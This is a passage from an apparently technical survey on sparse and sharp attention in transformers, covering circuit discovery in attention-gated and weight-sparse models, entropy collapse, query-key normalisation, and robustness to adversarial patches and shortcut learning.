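The head passes on information from one token at about a tenth of full strength. If the other logits fall to −2, their gates stay closed, but the weight on the open edge rises to 0.24. The head's output more than doubles because the logits changed for tokens that appear to have no part in it.

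The same example shows that the method can remove edges without making softmax sharper. Before gating, the 64 weights have an effective number of 57 tokens, which is close to uniform attention. After gating, one token supplies the whole output. The gate selects that token, and the penalty doesn't require the softmax weights to become more concentrated. An attention map of the open edges therefore correctly lists the tokens that contribute directly, but explaining how strongly they contribute also requires the logits of the closed edges.

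### Circuits with fewer heads and edges

Draye and colleagues first tried the idea on a toy model that adds two-digit numbers. Ordinary training spread information about every digit over all positions. When training included a penalty on edges, each digit of the answer attended to the two digits above it in the sum, and a later layer attended to the carried digit only when there was one.

For the language models, they used activation patching on pairs of similar prompts with different answers, and ranked each head or edge by how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the right answer. They then counted how many of the top-ranked components they had to keep, with the rest frozen, to recover 90% of the original preference.

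On one task, GPT-2 had to finish copying a sequence of letters. The original model needed 61 heads to reach 90%, and the sparse model needed 9. Those 9 had cleaner induction patterns, with each token attending to a single earlier token at a fixed distance. On the other tasks, which included completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a later year, and filling in a function's documentation, the sparse model's circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

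Some of the reduction in edges follows directly from the training. In the 14-token sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2's 144 heads have 15,120 possible edges. If 0.22% of them were open, the whole model would have only 33 edges for this sentence, so any dense circuit with more than 33 edges would have more than the sparse one. The reduction in heads is better evidence of a simpler mechanism, because the penalty applies to edges and doesn't directly require fewer heads.

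### How the ranking affects the comparison

Testing components one at a time works badly when they can stand in for each other. Suppose either of two heads is enough to copy a name. Replacing one changes nothing because the other still copies the name, so both score near zero and fall to the bottom of the ranking. The procedure then adds dozens of less useful heads before it reaches one that copies the name. Kamath and colleagues found this kind of compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, as an earlier section described.

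The penalty on edges discourages such duplicates, so the ranking probably works better on the sparse model than on the dense one. Part of the gap between 61 heads and 9 may therefore come from a worse search in the dense model rather than from a larger minimum circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing a sentence with a name needed only 26 of GPT-2's heads, although they used different prompts and a different test.

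Better search methods exist for ordinary models. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) learns which edges to keep by optimising them all together. On four standard tasks, it found circuits in unmodified GPT-2 that were more faithful than those from earlier methods, especially on harder tasks. Running such a search on both the original and the sparse model would show how much of the difference remains. The sparse model is still easier to analyse for anyone who has only a simple ranking.

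Another weakness is the small number of prompts. The copying result comes from one prompt, and the other comparisons use 20 prompts with a separate ranking of components for each. A circuit fitted to one prompt may not work on others. When Draye and colleagues pooled the scores across prompts to get one ranking per task, the sparse models still tended to have smaller circuits. They tried freezing the unused components at zero and at their average values, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model, so the sparse and dense circuits in a comparison may have been tested differently.

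### Attribution graphs with fewer routes

A single link in an attribution graph can depend on many attention heads. To count them, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and the sparse GPT-2. Transcoders reconstruct the output of the MLP layers from a small number of features. The researchers then blocked a single head or query-key pair and measured how much of each link in ten attribution graphs disappeared.

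The sparse model needed, on average, 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the dense model to account for 90% of a link. Computing one graph took minutes instead of several hours, because closed edges can be skipped. Skipping them relies on treating the softmax weights as fixed, which is standard for these graphs. When the model runs, a closed edge can still change an open edge's weight through the softmax denominator.

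The clearest case is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which both models complete with "small". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of the influence of size features on the answer, compared with more than 40 heads in the dense model. All five attend from the last token to "large". QK attribution shows that features for opposites and for size make the key at "large" match the query at the last token, and that features for text in quotation marks drive that query. Kamath and colleagues had described a similar mechanism in a different model.

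Five heads are few enough to inspect individually, which is an improvement over 40. However, this result comes from ten graphs on one small model. There is no comparable result for OLMo, the larger model, because training transcoders for it was too expensive.

### Whether the circuits describe the original model

The sparse GPT-2 predicts text about as well as the original, but it may do so differently. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two models on two tasks and found an overlap of 40–50%. The overlap between individual edges was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They conclude that retraining reorganises the computation, and say they never aimed to preserve the original circuit.

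Even the overlap between heads may be hard to interpret. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logic proofs. The ten top-ranked heads of a dense model and those of a model with 75% of its weights at zero had an overlap score of 0.67, which corresponds to eight shared heads. But many heads were tied in the ranking, and the software listed tied heads in a fixed order. With ties broken at random, the overlap score fell to 0.03, or about half a shared head out of ten. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.16, no better than a random baseline.

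Sheng and Fu trained their two models separately, so low overlap is less surprising there than in a retrained GPT-2. But ties could easily be a problem in gated models. If all of a head's gates are closed on a prompt, replacing its activation has no effect, so all such heads tie at exactly zero. If the list of top heads is longer than the number of active heads, the remaining places are filled according to the order of the heads in the software.

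Several tests could show whether a circuit from the sparse model also describes the original:

- Keep only the circuit's heads in the original model and freeze the others. The circuit should do better than random sets of the same size, and about as well as a set chosen from the original model directly.
- Use the circuit to predict mistakes on new prompts, then check whether the original model makes them too.
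- Repeat the retraining with different random seeds. If the runs give different circuits for the same task, they can't all describe the original.

Similar predictions are weaker evidence, because training made the two models' outputs more alike. The second test is the most demanding, and a study of weight-sparse models has passed a version of it.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Attention edges connect tokens, while a model's weights connect its internal components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

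Each circuit was found by learning which components to keep and fixing the rest at their average values. The circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on its training data. Removing a circuit from the full model severely reduced performance on the task. The learned search found much smaller circuits than a simple ranking did, which supports the concern about how the attention-gated models were compared with their originals.

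The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. An early layer detects whether a token contains a quotation mark and whether the mark is single or double. A head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

The circuit for closing nested lists works without sharp attention. One head has a query close to zero and the same key at every position, so it attends evenly to the whole context and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A second head uses this average to determine whether the list is nested. The circuit is easy to understand even though the first head's attention is as diffuse as possible.

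Understanding the average also let Gao and colleagues fool the model. Suppose two opening brackets mean a nested list and one means a flat list. In 20 tokens the averages are 0.10 and 0.05, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. In 40 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. Longer lists did cause this error in their tests, and an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list could cause the opposite error. The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar average.

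To connect the two kinds of model, they also trained a weight-sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, and they call the results preliminary.

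At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes predictions worse. Making the model wider can compensate, but a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense model. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. Gating attention in an existing model takes far less computation, but it leaves the weights as dense as before.

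### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A partial replication supports the main finding on weight sparsity. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer models on short stories and tested them on three tasks. On two tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

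Drori then compared the circuits with the models they came from and found serious differences. One task was to continue sentences such as "when mia was at the park" with "she" or "he". In the full model, a head attends sharply from the last token to the name. In the circuit, the same head attends evenly to every token. It can still produce the right answer because the search kept only values that respond to names, so the other words add almost nothing to the average. Anyone who read only the circuit would wrongly conclude that the head is diffuse in the model.

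The search could also find a circuit for a nonsensical task. Drori tested it on predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female names. About 30 components were enough for an accuracy above 95%, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. Elsewhere, a component that detected questions in the circuit did not do so in the full model.

The circuits also behaved differently on new inputs. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him". A model can get this right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second, and the rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on these sentences, so it mostly matched the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences with one man and one woman, and 77 runs gave accurate circuits. Many of these circuits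 failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, because they used the second rule.

Drori blames the search and does not reject weight-sparse training. A search that can remove any combination of components may find a combination whose effects happen to cancel in the right way. The study also set unused components to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which might give larger but more faithful circuits. One proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which unused components to remove, so a circuit passes only if it works whichever ones are removed.

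This risk is lower for the circuits from attention-gated models, because ranking components by their individual effects doesn't involve searching for convenient combinations. But recovering 90% of a preference on the same prompt is similar evidence. It shows that the components are sufficient for that answer, without showing whether the full model uses them in the same way.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found that some weight-sparse circuits aren't necessary either. They replaced each weight matrix in GPT-2 with a product of two sparse ones, then adjusted the nonzero values. They compared the result with a weight-sparse model they trained from scratch, which had the same number of nonzero weights and almost the same loss (3.44 and 3.45). On two of four tasks, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch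 didn't hurt performance, and sometimes improved it. Removing the circuits from the converted GPT-2 hurt performance on all four.

This is weaker evidence against weight-sparse training than it may seem. Only about 68% of the model's weights were zero, far fewer than in the original study, and Yan and colleagues ranked its components instead of learning which to keep. The result is more useful as a sign that researchers can get small circuits by converting an existing model, with much less text than training from scratch requires. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch.

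### Single weights and single neurons

If a weight-sparse model is easier to understand, its individual weights should have clear roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this by removing one weight at a time and recording where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

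| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, short stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison, and in them sparsity raises the share of weights with a short, reliable rule about sixfold. But in every model, at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no such rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested only weights in the layers that process each token separately, so the result doesn't show whether the weights that form queries and keys are easier to interpret.

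Those layers can also be made sparse by limiting how many neurons are active at a time. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. They did not change the attention. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to recover at least 95% of the probability of the model's answer, and the median was 12. To match the loss of a dense model, the sparse model needed layers eight times as wide.

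The three approaches count different things, so their figures can't rank them:

| What is sparse | Reported circuits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention edges (Draye and colleagues) | 1.4–4.5 times fewer heads, 5.4–97 times fewer query-key pairs | Loss higher by 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Weights (Gao and colleagues) | About 16 times fewer nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the computation |
| Active neurons (Korznikov and colleagues) | A median of 12 neurons per prompt | Layers eight times as wide |

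Each count also leaves out the part of the model that the method didn't simplify. Counting five attention heads, for example, omits the thousands of dense weights inside them. In the story model, the 12 neurons are easy to describe, but ordinary softmax heads carry information between them, and the circuit doesn't explain where those heads attend or why.

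## Whether sharp attention makes models brittle

A model can be brittle in at least three ways. Its training can break down, a small change to an input can change its answer, or it can rely on a shortcut, such as a word that happens to accompany the right label in the training data. Researchers have linked all three to sharp attention, separately from the failures on long inputs that earlier sections describe. In most of their evidence, sharp attention occurs alongside something else that explains the failure at least as well, usually fast-growing logits or a misleading feature in the data.

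### Entropy collapse

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked attention entropy while training transformers for images, translation, speech and language. When the loss oscillated or diverged, attention entropy usually fell to almost zero at about the same time. They call this fall in entropy "entropy collapse". Doubling the learning rate of a carefully tuned image model was enough to cause both entropy collapse and unstable training.

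They also prove that entropy can't fall this far unless the logits are large. If the vector of a head's T logits has a length of at most σ, the lowest possible entropy is

$$H_{\min} = \ln\big(1+(T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

For 100 tokens, this gives:

| Length of the logit vector (σ) | Lowest possible entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens |
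|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.48 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 0.0005 | 1.0005 |

Large logits make collapse possible but don't force it, since logits that are all large and equal leave attention uniform.

Large logits also make learning less stable. A logit is a product of a query and a key, so the gradient for each grows with the size of the other. Suppose the query and key are single numbers, both equal to 1, and a training step adds 0.1 times the gradient to each. Both rise to 1.1, and the logit rises from 1 to 1.21. If both start at 10, they rise to 11 and the logit rises from 100 to 121. A change of 21 can move all of a head's weight from one token to another, which changes the information later layers receive. Optimisers such as Adam even out the step sizes, but adding 0.1 to both numbers still raises the logit by about 2.0 when they start at 10, compared with 0.21 when they start at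 1.

### A test with temperature

Zhai and colleagues tested whether sharp attention destabilizes training by lowering the temperature of every head in an image transformer from 1 to 0.1 partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, during warmup, when the learning rate is still rising, entropy in the first layer fell to near zero and training became unstable. At that epoch, temperatures below about 0.15 caused instability and those above 0.16 did not. When they lowered the temperature at epoch 50 instead, entropy fell less and the model recovered, although its final accuracy was lower than without the change.

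They also measured the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. Above a threshold that depends on the optimiser and learning rate, training steps overshoot and diverge. The early change in temperature pushed the curvature past this threshold, but the late change didn't.

This is the most direct evidence that sharpening attention can destabilise training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness. Dividing the logits by 0.1 makes them ten times as large, but it also means that every later update to the query and key matrices changes the logits ten times as much. Those faster changes could cause the instability even if sharp weights are harmless. Zhai and colleagues say it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes the instability.

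Their remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value (the most it can lengthen a vector) and multiplies it by a learned number. The model can still represent the same functions, but the size of each matrix changes more smoothly. On an image task, seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup diverged with standard training, while all eight converged with σReparam. In translation models with 50-layer encoders and decoders, all three ordinary runs failed and all three runs with σReparam succeeded. Since the method changes every linear layer, not just attention, its success doesn't prove that low entropy was the cause either.

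Timing also matters. *Learning Less Is More* (2026), a paper on pretraining, reports that attention in the upper layers harms training when it specialises before the vectors it reads have matured. Slowing the learning of the query and key matrices in those layers delays that specialisation. Correia and colleagues' translation heads, some of which became denser before they became sparse, fit the same pattern.

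### Benign and malignant collapse

A head can have zero entropy in very different ways. In these two attention maps, each row shows how one of four tokens distributes its weight:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first map, every token attends to itself, so the head's outputs can all differ. In the second, every token attends to the first token, so they all receive the same vector. The first map has rank 4 because none of its rows is a combination of the others, while the second has rank 1.

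In *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, Qi, He and colleagues (2025) found that in models that trained normally, tokens could come to attend almost entirely to themselves. They call this benign collapse, since the attention layer merely acts like a linear layer applied to each token. In models whose training crashed, the attention maps were sparse and low-rank, which they call malignant collapse.

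Qi and colleagues trace malignant collapse to the product of the query and key matrices. This product stretches vectors in many directions in a successful model, but in a crashed one almost all the stretching was in fewer than ten, and the largest singular value had jumped to around 200,000. They prove that if the token vectors are also of low rank, the attention map is very likely to be sparse and of low rank. The tokens then receive similar information and become more alike. This confines the next gradient to fewer directions, which strengthens the effect.

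Their remedy limits how much one training step can change a weight matrix W. If G is the proposed change before scaling by the learning rate η, then

$$\eta \le \tau\,\frac{\sigma_1(W)}{\sigma_1(G)}$$

where σ₁ is the largest singular value and τ is about 0.004 or 0.005. The largest singular value can then grow by at most about half a percent per step, apart from the effect of weight decay. An image model trained this way without warmup reached 80.6% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for ordinary training with warmup. Ordinary training without warmup crashed. The remedy doesn't limit attention entropy, which suggests that the speed and direction of weight growth matter more than sharpness. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) takes a similar approach, choosing learning rates that limit how fast the logits change.

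The two studies disagree about rank. Zhai and colleagues write that attention keeps a high rank during entropy collapse, and use this to distinguish it from a different failure in which all tokens become alike. Qi and colleagues later observed low rank in their crashed models and support this with attention maps. Zhai and colleagues mention rank only briefly, so the later account has better evidence.

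Low rank and low entropy together don't guarantee a crash. A head with an attention sink also has a map like the second one above, and stable language models have many such heads. These heads are probably harmless because they add almost nothing to the tokens' vectors, so the tokens stay distinct.

Very large logits can be harmless too. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the largest logit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is about 4,800, and that the 26 to 28 heads with logits above 100 are sink heads. During further training, the largest logit stayed within 1% of its original value. However, that training barely changed the query and key weights, so although the result shows that a model can tolerate large logits, it doesn't show that a model can develop them safely.

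### What query-key normalisation does to sharpness

Query-key normalisation, or QK-norm, is now a common way to keep logits under control. It divides each query and key by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ:

$$\hat q = \gamma_q\,\frac{q}{\text{RMS}(q)}, \qquad \hat k = \gamma_k\,\frac{k}{\text{RMS}(k)}$$

QK-norm limits the spread of a head's logits but doesn't rule out sharp attention. With gains of 1, every query and key with d entries has length √d, so after the usual division by √d, the logit is √d times the cosine of the angle between them. For d = 128, logits range from −11.3 to 11.3, which allows a spread of 22.6, and larger gains widen the range. A head needs a spread of 16.0 to put 90% of its weight on one of a million tokens. In the models of *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), confident retrieval required a spread of 7.6, and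 the normalised heads could reach at least 20.5. One model with a limit of 36.9 still never learned to retrieve, so something other than the range prevented it from learning.

QK-norm prevents a head from using the length of the query to vary its sharpness from token to token. Without QK-norm, doubling a query's length sharpens attention as much as halving the temperature, but with QK-norm it leaves the attention weights unchanged. Key length has a different effect, since a longer key strengthens a token's match with every query that points in a similar direction.

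Models use the information in the lengths of keys when they have it. In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) shuffled these lengths between texts in models with 190 million parameters. The loss rose by 0.188 in the ordinary model and by 0.0001 in the one with QK-norm. Their alternative to QK-norm, QK-MAP, builds queries and keys from sines and cosines of the token's vector, which stay bounded but still vary with the vector's length. At 7 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.86 with QK-MAP, 2.89 with ordinary attention and 2.90 with QK-norm.

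QK-norm may also make it harder for models to find information in long texts. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 comparable models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Adding QK-norm to the Llama 3 design and changing where its layers normalise their vectors lowered its score on HELMET, a set of long-context tests, by 3.8 points. Reversing both changes in the Olmo 3 design raised its score by 6 points. All the models with QK-norm put less attention on a hidden fact when they read the text. But training always diverged with the changed layer normalisation and no QK-norm, so the lower scores came with more stable training.

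It isn't clear whether QK-norm makes attention more diffuse overall. Bertsch and colleagues found lower entropy and weaker attention sinks in models with QK-norm, but they cite an earlier study that found higher entropy. Measuring entropy without the sink would help resolve the conflict.

It also matters whether heads are normalised together or separately. Olmo 3 normalises the queries of all heads in a layer together, and does the same for keys, so the queries and keys of a single head can still grow. In a layer with 32 heads, one head could in principle have nearly all the length of both vectors, which would make its logits almost 32 times as large as with an equal split. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a few heads came to dominate and the gradient eventually spiked. Normalising each head separately prevented this.

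QK-Clip acts only when an attention logit gets too large. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes checking the logits every ten training steps. If a head's largest logit exceeds 100, or 200 for long texts, the method scales down that head's query and key matrices. Logits this large allow far sharper attention than any head needs, so clipping limits runaway growth but has little effect on a head's ability to select tokens.

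The remedies vary in how well they work:

- *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports lower logits and fewer large gradient spikes with QK-norm than with QK-Clip in a model with 400 million parameters.
- *Musec* (2026) finds that clipping improves training with Muon, a recent optimiser, but still fails at the highest learning rate on two of three models. Large logits are therefore not the only source of instability.
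- In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model for data in tables, growing attention scales preceded sudden jumps in the gradient and the loss. With QK-norm, the learned gains kept growing but the loss stayed almost constant.
- *TQL* (2026) studies transformers that predict future rewards. In these models, QK-norm and σReparam raise attention entropy and improve performance, but don't consistently prevent collapse.

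### Sparse attention can speed up learning

*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that sharp selection is not inherently bad for training. On eight tasks, most of them based on formal languages, transformers with top-k attention, which restricts each head to the tokens with the highest logits, learned faster than those with full attention and generalised as well or better. Fixed patterns, such as attending only to nearby tokens, gave no such benefit.

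Ram and colleagues' explanation concerns how strongly the output of softmax can respond to a change in its input. Their guarantee gets worse as the range of the logits widens. Suppose a head has logits of 6, 5.5, 5, 1 and −2, a range of 8. Keeping the top three reduces the range to 1, whereas a fixed pattern might keep 6 and −2 and leave the range at 8. When the softmax is more stable, the loss changes less abruptly as the parameters change, which improves the guarantees for both learning speed and generalisation. They also measured smaller ranges and estimated a more stable loss in their trained models.

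The argument supports sparse attention but not necessarily sharp attention. The three remaining tokens have weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the head still spreads its attention among them. A sharp softmax needs a wide range of logits, which weakens the guarantee.

### Diffuse tokens in reinforcement learning

Diffuse attention can also accompany unstable training. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes solutions to problems and training strengthens the correct ones. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base this way on mathematics, but restricted the updates to a fifth of the tokens in each solution. They chose these tokens by the normalised entropy of the model's attention when it produced them.

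| Tokens used for updates | AIME (competition problems) | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8% | 34.4% |
| Random 20% | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| Sharpest 20% | 5.6% | 31.7% |
| Most diffuse 20%, all runs | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Most diffuse 20%, runs that did not collapse | 12.3% | 35.8% |
| All, with more weight on sharp tokens at first and on diffuse ones later | 9.8% | 37.2% |

Five of eight runs trained on the most diffuse tokens collapsed, producing very short answers, answers of erratic length or degenerate reasoning. The gradients from these tokens were large but often pointed away from the gradient for all tokens. Training on the sharpest tokens gave steadier updates, which at first aligned well with the gradient for all tokens (a cosine of about 0.7), but it improved the model less.

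The three surviving runs did unusually well on AIME, but counting only the runs that survived makes the method look better than it is. The last row is stronger evidence that diffuse tokens carry a useful signal, because it doesn't depend on discarding failed runs.

The experiment selected tokens without changing how the model attends. Tokens with diffuse attention may be the points where a solution combines several earlier steps, which could make their gradients volatile regardless of how attention is distributed. Li and colleagues did rule out two simpler explanations, the token's position in the answer and the model's uncertainty about the next token.

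Very low and very high attention entropy can occur in the same failing model. Jha and Reagen removed the normalisation layers and most of the other nonlinear operations from GPT-2 small. Many heads in the deeper layers collapsed to near-zero entropy, and training failed. But 45% of heads, mostly in the early layers, had an entropy in the top quarter of the observed range. Low entropy is a useful warning sign of a training failure, but neither low nor high entropy is a reliable diagnosis.

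### Why a sharp head is stable until it switches

Once a model is trained, the question is how much a small change in the input can alter a head's weights. When two tokens' logits differ by δ at temperature θ, the first has a weight of p = 1/(1 + e^(−δ/θ)), the formula for near-ties from the first section. This weight changes with the gap at a rate of

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}p}{\mathrm{d}\delta} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\theta}$$

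The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the tokens tie and 0.0099 when one of them has 99% of the weight. A saturated head therefore hardly responds to small changes. Near a tie, dividing by a low temperature makes it respond very strongly. The table shows what happens to the first token's weight when a change in the input reduces the gap by 0.2:

| Change in the gap | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.01 |
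|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 2.8 | 0.953 to 0.943 | Above 0.9999 throughout | Above 0.9999 throughout |
| From 0.1 to −0.1 | 0.525 to 0.475 | 0.731 to 0.269 | 0.99995 to 0.00005 |

Sharp attention is more robust than diffuse attention in the first row and much more fragile in the second. You can't tell from the attention map alone which case applies, because at temperature 0.01 attention looks equally sharp whether the gap is 0.1 or 3.

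Temperature doesn't affect the point at which a head switches from one token to another, which depends on how large the gap between their scores is compared with how much a change in the input can move it. Doubling the length of a query vector doubles the gap, but it also doubles the effect of any change in the keys, so the head becomes sharper without getting further from a switch. A head is robustly sharp when its query matches one key clearly better than the others. Even a complete switch does no harm if the two tokens have similar value vectors.

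Saturation can also make a model seem more robust than it is. Many attacks use the model's gradients to find a damaging change to the input, and a saturated head passes almost no gradient back through its attention weights. An attack may therefore fail even when a small change would switch the head's attention to a different token.

### Over-focused attention in image models

In vision transformers, which treat square patches of an image as tokens, attention often concentrates on very few tokens. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) calls this token overfocusing and adds that the few important tokens are often unstable. It proposes averaging neighbouring patches so that more of them take part in attention, and adding a training term that encourages different tokens to have different attention patterns. The training term targets the case in which all tokens attend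 to the same few patches. This case involves the attention map's rank as well as its sharpness, since a map in which each patch attends sharply to a different one would already satisfy the term.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness deliberately with adversarial patches. In 2022, Lovisotto and colleagues described attacks in which a small altered region of an image draws the attention of the other regions. With softmax, one patch can be enough. If an image has 196 patches and an attacker gives one of them a logit 10 above all the rest, that patch gets 99% of the attention weight, although it covers only about 0.5% of the image.

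Diffuse attention doesn't protect against this attack. If the 195 other patches have equal logits, the attacker's patch needs a logit 7.5 higher to take 90% of the weight. If one legitimate patch is already 5 above the others, the attacker's patch needs to be 8.0 above the rest, so the sharper head is slightly harder to capture. The attack is possible because one patch can raise its logit for many queries at once, for example by having a very long key.

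*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving all keys the same length while leaving queries free, so each token's query can still set how sharply it attends. In one example, an ordinary model recognises a picture of several macaws from the birds in the top half. When the researchers cover that half with noise, the model labels the remaining birds as spoonbills. The QUEST model attends to all the birds more evenly and still recognises them. In a larger image model, QUEST raised the overlap between the highlighted region and the true object from 36% to 54%.

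They also attacked a small image classifier with slight changes to its input images:

| Attack | Ordinary attention | QUEST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| FGSM, one step along the gradient | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, repeated gradient steps | 43.7% | 45.3% |
| SPSA, which estimates gradients from random changes | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| Auto, a combination of four attacks | 26.6% | 27.3% |

QUEST is more accurate under every attack, but it is also 0.8 points more accurate on clean images, and its lead under the combined attack is no larger than that. The gain against SPSA is the most convincing, because that attack doesn't rely on the model's gradients and so is less likely to fail through saturation alone. None of these attacks uses a conspicuous patch, so the results don't show how well QUEST resists one.

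There is little evidence that changing the normalisation makes models more robust on text. When Tao and colleagues replaced 5% of the words in a text with "AAA", perplexity rose by 56% with ordinary attention, 59% with QK-norm and QUEST, and 60% with QK-MAP. QK-MAP still had the lowest perplexity on the damaged text, but only because it predicted the clean text better. In Govindarajan and colleagues' own test with a 90-million-parameter model, perplexity rose by 91% with both ordinary attention and QUEST.

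These results don't show that sharp attention by itself makes models fragile. The failures in image models come from many tokens relying on the same few patches, and QUEST reduces these failures while still letting heads attend sharply.

### Shortcuts and attention to identity words

A classifier trained to detect hate speech may learn that words such as "women" or "Muslim" indicate hatred, because hateful posts in its training data mention them often. It can then label a harmless sentence containing one of these words as hateful. In 2022, Attanasio and colleagues proposed entropy-based attention regularisation, which adds a term to the training loss that penalises low attention entropy. This is meant to make the model use more of the context, without requiring a list of identity words in advance.

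Raising attention entropy doesn't necessarily stop a model from relying on a word. Suppose an identity word has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 1. If training lowers the weight to 0.1 but lengthens the vector to 9, the word contributes as much as before, although the attention map looks more balanced. The hidden states of other words can also carry information about the identity word. A better test of reliance is to swap one identity word for another and see whether the prediction changes.

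Govindarajan and colleagues studied how sharp attention and shortcuts interact in a controlled setting. They trained a one-layer transformer to find the one vector in a sequence that contained the answer. The reliable clue was that this vector came from a different distribution from the others. In about half of the training examples, the answer vector also resembled a fixed vector. This second clue was easier to learn but was absent from the other examples.

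Models that learned only the shortcut scored 50–80% on the training data and 20–40% on the test data. During training, the keys of the answer vectors with the easy clue grew longer and took more of the attention. The training signal that reaches a token through softmax is proportional to the token's attention weight, so the other vectors had less influence on what the model learned. Sharp attention can therefore keep a model relying on a shortcut, but only if the data already contains the misleading clue.

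With QUEST, models found the correct solution in 58% of runs across all the settings tested, the highest rate of any method compared. Normalising both queries and keys almost never worked, because part of the reliable clue was in the vector's length, which normalisation discards. The correct solution requires the model to pick out a single vector, so it needs attention as sharp as the shortcut requires, and a penalty on low entropy would discourage both.
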